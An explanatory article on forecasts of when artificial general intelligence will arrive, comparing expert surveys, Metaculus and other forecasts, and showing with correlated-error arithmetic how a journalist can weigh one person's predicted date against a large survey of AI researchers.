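|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panelists agree AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Median date, if they do | 2050 | 2047 |

The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees, or does so only after 2100. The experts also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, under the same condition. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the last two points reaches 50% in about 2057. This is only an estimate, because it combines medians from separate questions, and the median expert may differ between them. By this estimate, a newspaper that reported "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050" would make them sound about seven years more optimistic than they are.

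The question is also about when panelists will agree that AGI exists, which may not be when it appears. If AGI arrives in 2045 and the panel argues about it until 2048, the correct answer is 2048. Panelists who doubt that their colleagues will ever recognise AGI have a reason to give a low probability even if they expect AGI soon. But using a panel as the judge avoids having to test a system against the best professionals in every occupation, which nobody could do.

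The panel's medians also don't show how much its experts disagree. In another survey, a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%.

### Public forecasts and model forecasts

In July 2026, the median forecasts for Metaculus's two well-known AGI questions were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker system must pass tests that include holding a conversation, solving school mathematics problems and playing an old video game. The stronger one must also pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to identify it as a machine, and must assemble a complicated model car.

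The Metaculus date of 2032 is 18 years earlier than the institute's expert median. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, but neither standard is harder in every respect. The institute's is harder in breadth and cost, while the Metaculus standard includes building a model car, which takes physical skill that the institute's definition doesn't require. The forecasters also differ. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and people who expect AGI soon may be keener to answer a question about it. Comparing the two medians can't separate these causes, but giving the same forecasters both questions would show how much the definitions matter.

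The AI Futures Project's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 concerns a different event. Such a system only has to make human AI researchers unnecessary inside one company. It doesn't have to be on sale or be good at other work, such as accounting. Someone could expect it in 2027 and still accept the institute's date of 2050 for AGI, but only if they thought automating AI research would do little to speed up progress on other kinds of work. The project's forecasters think it would speed up progress a great deal. They are also a handful of people using a model and their own judgement, so their agreement on 2027 is not comparable to agreement among 1,580 researchers.

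| Forecasters | Answers from | Event | Condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | None stated | 2098 |
| Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees AI outperforms top professionals in non-physical work | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
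| Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as for the experts | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system passes four tests, including a physical one | None | 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI makes the best human AI researchers unnecessary | No deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

The last column isn't a ranking from pessimists to optimists, because the rows describe different events.

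Experts expect AI later than the public does in some surveys and sooner in others. The computer scientist Toby Walsh found in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (2018) that experts in AI and robotics typically gave dates for human-level performance decades later than non-experts did. The institute's panel now shows the opposite pattern. Its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, while the public's median was 2037. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than experts on 71% of the panel's forecasts.

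These results needn't conflict, because Walsh asked about broad human-level ability, while many of the panel's questions are about specific measures that most of the public has never heard of. The two groups of non-experts may also have been very different. Still, the results together are a good reason to doubt that the public generally expects AI sooner than researchers do.

### Why the dates have moved earlier

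Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved by only a year or two, while the date for full automation of labour moved 26 years further into the future. In the fourteen months before October 2023, the first date came forward by about 13 years and the second by 48. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during those months. Researchers may have changed their minds because of what these systems could do, or because people around them had started to talk about AGI. The 2023 survey may also have reached different people.

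AI Impacts widened its sample in 2023 from two venues to six, which could have made the date earlier if the new venues had more authors educated in Asia. But even with the 44-year regional gap from 2016, the share of authors educated in Asia would have had to grow by about 30 percentage points to move an average of the dates by 13 years. AI Impacts found that widening the sample barely changed answers about existential risk. This is mildly reassuring, though people can agree about risk and still expect very different dates.

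The date in the next survey was five years earlier even though the survey used the same six venues, so a wider sample can't explain that change. A difference in who responded might explain it, since the response rate fell from 15% to 10%.

The method of analysis doesn't explain the whole trend either. Grace and colleagues report that in 2016 the median researcher gave a 50% chance of full automation within 100 years. In 2023 the corresponding figure was 70 years. Both figures are raw survey answers, so they don't depend on curve fitting.

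The institute's panel offers a better test because it can follow the same people. The institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how much AI would affect society by 2040. They answered on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. New participants can't have caused this, so at least some people raised their expectations. But the change was small. About three-quarters stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than a level and 11% went down by more than a level. The question was also about impact, not dates, so someone could raise their answer because they expect the same technology to matter more, without expecting it sooner.

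It is harder to tell whether people were responding to evidence or to fashion. They had evidence, since AI had passed many tests sooner than forecasters expected. Fashion would probably move researchers' distant dates for AGI without improving their forecasts of next year's results, while learning from evidence should improve those short-range forecasts too. Surveys could check this by asking the same people for both kinds of forecast over several years.

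Repeated changes to forecasts in one direction would suggest a third possibility, that researchers respond to evidence too slowly. If a group gives high-level machine intelligence a 40% chance by 2047 but expects to raise this to 50% after another year of progress, it already has a reason to say 50%. If forecasters used everything they knew, the probability they gave to a fixed date would rise and fall with no predictable trend. The AI Impacts date has moved earlier in the last two surveys, but two moves aren't enough to establish a pattern.

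The newest AI Impacts answers are also almost two years old. If the date had kept moving five years earlier every fourteen months, a survey in November 2026 would have given about 2034. Whether it would have depends on how those researchers interpreted events since December 2024. We can't infer that from the institute's more recent panel, which answered a different question.

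## How to weigh one person's date against a survey

Suppose Clara, who is 60, says in 2026, "I'll be 70 when machines can do anything we can." A journalist wants to report her remark beside the newest AI Impacts survey, in which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. The journalist could ignore Clara, count her as one more researcher, or treat her as someone who knows something the researchers didn't. The journalist can usually decide by asking Clara a few questions.

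### What to ask the speaker

Clara has named a year, 2036, but not a probability or an exact event. The journalist should ask for both before mentioning the survey. Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes an experiment in which people estimated the height of a Chicago skyscraper and then chose how to ask someone else for a second opinion. About 40% chose a question that revealed their own estimate. If the journalist asks, "Researchers say 2042, do you agree?", Clara will probably move her date towards 2042, and her answer will partly repeat the survey.

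Suppose she replies that she sees a 50% chance that by 2036 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone uses them. This matches the survey's question about high-level machine intelligence, so her median is six years earlier than the researchers' date. If she had meant that machines could do every occupation, the matching date would be 2098, and hers would be 62 years earlier.

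She might also have meant that machines will have taken most people's jobs, which neither survey question covers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. A journalist who compares Clara's date for lost jobs with the researchers' date for feasibility could mistake a similar lag for a disagreement.

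The form of the question may also partly explain why Clara's date is six years earlier than the survey's. Researchers who had to name a year, as she did, gave earlier dates than those who had to give probabilities.

The journalist should then ask what evidence Clara has that the researchers lacked when they answered in December 2024. She may mention AI's test results from 2025 and 2026. These are public, so they are a reason to doubt that the survey is up to date, but not to prefer her date to anyone else's. If she has used unreleased systems at an AI company, she may know something that most of the researchers still don't.

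Finally, would she give the same date if she were 80? She would if she extrapolated a trend to 2036 and only then worked out that she would be 70, in which case her age is just another way to state the date. If she would say 2031 instead, her date depends on how long she expects to live.

People may not know their own reasons, so their old statements are better evidence than their answers to a hypothetical question. If Clara said at 50 that she would see such machines by 60, her date has moved from 2026 to 2036 and the wait is still ten years. A forecaster who had honestly expected faster progress might have moved the date in the same way, so the journalist should ask Clara what changed her mind. Age barely correlates with the predicted wait in public predictions, so the journalist needs evidence about Clara herself before concluding that her age explains her date.

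### Why 1,580 researchers count for so few

Averaging many forecasts cancels errors in opposite directions, but it can't remove an error that everyone makes. In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, Stafford describes an audience of about 5,000 whose average guess for the height of the Eiffel Tower was 344 metres, close to the true 324. Their average guess for the number of Roman emperors was 19.5, far below the true 134. Stafford assumes that people relied on the famous emperors they could remember, in which case asking another 5,000 people with the same memories would not have improved the average.

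AI researchers share sources of error too. In December 2024 they had seen many of the same systems and read many of the same papers, and none knew how fast AI would improve in 2025. If this made one researcher's date too late, it probably made other researchers' dates too late as well.

To measure the effect, suppose that every respondent's error has variance s² and that the errors of any two respondents have correlation ρ. The average of n forecasts then has an error variance of s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent forecasts would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of respondents:

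m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,580 respondents and ρ = 0.3, m is 1,580/474.7, or about 3.3. It can't exceed 1/ρ however many people answer, and 100 respondents would also give about 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such limits tend to be "remarkably low" and that the value of each added source can fall rapidly. The October 2026 poll of 103 researchers reported by Playtech therefore loses little by being small, and its size matters less than who answered.

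The 0.3 is an assumption. The survey answers can't reveal ρ, because an error that all respondents share doesn't make them disagree. Researchers could estimate ρ from many settled questions answered by the same people, but they can't do that for AGI, which will arrive only once if at all. They could also rely on judgement. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) found that experience with the quantities involved somewhat improved people's estimates of correlations, and that averaging several methods could help. It is safer to try several values of ρ than to rely on one.

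### Combining Clara's date with the survey's

Clara's median is 10 years from 2026, and the survey's is 16. Forecasts of long waits tend to miss by more years than forecasts of short ones, so it makes sense to average the logarithms of the waits. If Clara's weight is w, the combined wait is 10^w × 16^(1−w) years.

Suppose first that Clara's errors are as large as a typical researcher's, and that they correlate with the researchers' errors as much as those correlate with one another. She then counts as one more respondent added to the survey's 1,580, so her best weight is 1/1,581 and the date stays at 2042. The same weight suits anyone who follows the same news as AI researchers and thinks about it in the same way, however well they argue.

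If her errors are the same size as theirs but independent of them, she counts as one forecaster and the survey counts as 3.3. Her weight is then 1/(1 + 3.3), or about 0.23. The combined forecast is a wait of about 14.4 years, which gives 2040.

Most people's errors are probably correlated with researchers' errors, but less closely than researchers' errors are with each other. If Clara's errors are the same size as a researcher's and have correlation c with each researcher's, her best weight is (V − c)/(1 + V − 2c), where V is 1/m, or 0.30. For c = 0.15, her weight is 0.15 and the combined date is 2041. Her weight would be higher if she were more accurate. If her errors were independent of researchers' errors and typically half as large, her weight would be about 0.55 and the combined date 2038.

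If her date rests on her age alone, it contains no information about AI. Its weight is zero, and the date stays at 2042.

Changing ρ affects both Clara's weight and the uncertainty around the survey's date. In the 2023 survey, the middle 70% of researchers gave waits of 7 to 50 years, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.95 in the natural logarithm of the wait. This spread reflects only the errors that researchers don't share, so the table adds the shared error implied by each ρ. It assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that Clara's are independent.

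| Assumed ρ | Effective number of researchers | Range with a two-thirds chance of containing the true date | Clara's weight | Combined date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 2038–2048 | 0.09 | 2041 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 2035–2056 | 0.23 | 2040 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2032–2067 | 0.33 | 2040 |

The combined date barely changes, because waits of 10 and 16 years are fairly close, but the range more than triples in width. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* similarly found that a combined distribution is "quite sensitive" to dependence between its sources. At ρ = 0.3, Clara's 2036 falls inside the range around the researchers' date, so the two forecasts hardly contradict each other.

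These calculations are rough because they treat 2042 as an average of individual forecasts, whereas AI Impacts averages whole probability curves. They can help a journalist decide how prominently to report Clara's date, but "2040" is too rough to publish as a finding.

### Research on combining judgements

Many people underestimate how much averaging forecasts reduces error. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, told 96 adults about five forecasters whose estimates of film attendance missed by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people on average. Asked how far the average of the five forecasts would miss, 67 of the adults said 30. That would be right only if all five forecasters always erred in the same direction, because their errors partly cancel whenever some guess too high and others too low.

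If AGI arrives in 2039, for example, Clara and the survey will each be off by three years, but a simple average of their dates will be exactly right. If it arrives in 2050, they will be off by 14 and 8 years and the average by 11. In that case, averaging does no better or worse than picking one of the two dates at random.

Mannes and colleagues compared several strategies on 40 sets of laboratory estimates and on economists' forecasts of six American economic indicators between 1969 and 2009. The table shows how much each strategy reduced error compared with the average individual. The small groups had two to ten members.

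| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average everyone | 37% | 21% |
| Follow the person with the best latest result | 12% | 15% |
| Follow the person with the best long record | 25% | 10% |
| Average a small group with the best latest results | 34% | 26% |
| Average a small group with the best long records | 42% | 24% |

In both kinds of data, following the best individual did worse than averaging everyone. One reason is that past success is partly luck. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel in the second half of 2005, but his forecasts for the first half of 2006 ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation. Averaging a few good forecasters keeps some of the benefit of selection without depending on one person's luck. For the economic forecasts, averaging the three people with the best latest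 results was enough to beat the average of the whole panel.

In *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues similarly found mathematically that a weighted average of a group's judgements is almost always better than trying to pick the best member, even if the members are biased, unless the best member can be identified with certainty. They also found that the best person to add to a group is the one whose judgements differ most from everyone else's, ideally with errors in the opposite direction. Clara's date could therefore deserve some weight even if she is less accurate than a typical AI researcher, provided she reached it in a different way.

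A good record can also mislead if it comes from easy questions that most forecasters got right. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) instead measured how much the group's score changes when one person's forecasts are removed. This rewards people who are right when most of the group is wrong. They tested this on volunteers' forecasts of 104 current events, using a scale on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always answers 50% scores 75.

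| Method, using the 420 people with at least ten forecasts | Average score |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 83.7 |
| Weights based on each person's own past score | 77.4 |
| Weights based on past contribution, leaving out people who made the group worse | 88.3 |

The contribution weights also outperformed the simple average on 90 later events, scoring 87.9 compared with 83.6. When Budescu and Chen applied the method to professional forecasts of European inflation, a simple average of the six best contributors scored highest, at 62.6, compared with 57.9 for all the forecasters.

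Even with weighting, forecasts of European economic growth scored 54.5, below the 57.2 that anyone could have earned by giving every outcome the same probability. Weighting can't supply knowledge that forecasters lack, and they may lack it for AGI dates. Skill also didn't transfer well between inflation and growth. Only 27% of the forecasters improved the group's forecasts of both, while 41% improved one and not the other. This is another reason to doubt that skill at predicting AI test scores carries over to AGI dates.

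A journalist who wants an alternative to the survey should still look for several people with good records on AI questions, preferably people who disagree. Five forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.1 are worth about 3.6 independent ones, which is slightly more than 1,580 researchers are worth if their errors correlate at 0.3. If the five constantly read one another's work and their errors correlate at 0.6, they are worth only about 1.5.

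A group whose members agree may look more convincing. In research described by the Fuqua School of Business, people who saw only the expertise of four business consultants preferred a varied group, but people who saw only the consultants' predictions were more willing to trust consultants who agreed with one another.

### When one person deserves more weight

Clara's case is strongest if she knows something important that the survey's respondents didn't. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. If Clara's colleague has used the same unreleased system and says 2050, the journalist should report both dates or explain why Clara's is better.

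An explicit model also helps, because other people can check it. If Clara says she expects the length of tasks AI can do to double every four months, a reader who thinks eight months is more likely can use her model to recalculate the date instead of relying on her authority. A model still deserves little weight if its main inputs are guesses, and a precise result can hide this.

A scored record would be the best evidence of skill, but nobody has one for AGI dates. The nearest substitute is a record of short-range AI forecasts, which should cover many questions, give probabilities stated in advance, and include the forecasts that failed. One famous success isn't enough, as Sohn's results show.

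The survey's age is another reason to consider someone else's date. If the researchers' date has kept moving at its recent pace, it is now about 2034. Clara's date of 2036 would then be later than theirs, and giving her a weight of 0.23 would delay the combined date by about five months. Updating the survey could therefore change the comparison by eight years, while giving Clara a generous weight changes it by only two.

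People tend to trust individuals too much. Mannes and colleagues asked students to predict interest rates over 24 periods using the forecasts of 11 economists, whose past errors they could see. Students who had to choose between one economist and the average of all 11 picked a single economist 80% of the time. Other students could also average any smaller group. Only 16 of all 80 students did better than they would have by always using the average of the 11.

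The students at least had records to go on. Mannes and colleagues cite other research in which people mistook confidence and talkativeness for expertise, and journalists looking for someone to quote are likely to find confident, talkative people. If the journalist chose Clara because her date was striking, whatever made it so different from everyone else's may also have made it very inaccurate. If the journalist can't name any evidence or skill that sets Clara apart from the survey's respondents, her date should get a weight close to 1/1,581.

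### What a suspected motive changes

Clara may want machines to arrive by 2036 because she hopes they will extend her life. That motive matters if it makes her less likely to change her date when the evidence changes. If she would have said 2036 whether AI was improving quickly or slowly, we learn nothing about AI from her date.

But this doesn't show that 2036 is wrong. AI could reach the required level that year for reasons unrelated to Clara's hopes. Giving her date no weight leaves the researchers' forecast at 2042. Her hope isn't evidence for a later date, so it would be a mistake to move the forecast later because of it.

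The journalist will rarely be sure about a motive. If there is a 50% chance that Clara's date rests on her age alone and a 50% chance that it is an independent forecast as good as a researcher's, the weight on her date should be about half of 0.23, or 0.12, which gives a combined date of 2041. Evidence that she would have said 2036 at any age would raise the weight again, even if she still hopes to benefit.

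A bias of known size is less damaging than an unpredictable one. If events had always taken 1.5 times as long as Clara forecast, the journalist could multiply her ten years by 1.5 and treat 2041 as her date, and her hopes would hardly matter. Without such a record, nobody knows how large a correction to make.

The same standard should apply to people with a motive to give late dates, and to survey respondents, whose hopes can influence their answers even when they are anonymous. A journalist who looks for motives only in people who expect AI soon, and discounts their forecasts, will be left with a set skewed toward late dates.

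### Three ways to report the date

Adamczewski recommends reporting at least two points from a survey's probability curve. A news story may have room for only one sentence, but that sentence can still avoid the worst mistakes. If Clara Diaz has given a clear definition and a probability, the journalist could write:

> Clara Diaz, 60, thinks there is a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2036. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave the same odds for 2042.

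This sentence compares forecasts of the same event at the same probability and shows how old the survey is. It gives Diaz's age without implying that her age explains her forecast.

If she has said only that she will live to see human-level AI, a different sentence is needed:

Diaz, who is 60, expects to live to see human-level AI but gives no odds. In December 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be doing every task by 2042, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every job by 2098.

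Here the journalist gives both of the researchers' dates, which shows how much the date depends on a definition that Diaz hasn't supplied. The journalist also doesn't turn Diaz's remark about her lifetime into a median date.

If she has given a date and also talked about her hopes, the journalist could write:

Diaz, who says she hopes AI will extend her life, gives it a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task by 2036. That is six years before the date from a 2024 survey of researchers. But at least 15% of researchers who named a year in 2023 chose a year before 2036.

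This sentence reports her hope in her own terms without using it to dismiss the date. It also mentions the researchers who gave earlier dates, which keeps readers from assuming that only someone with a personal stake in AI would say 2036.
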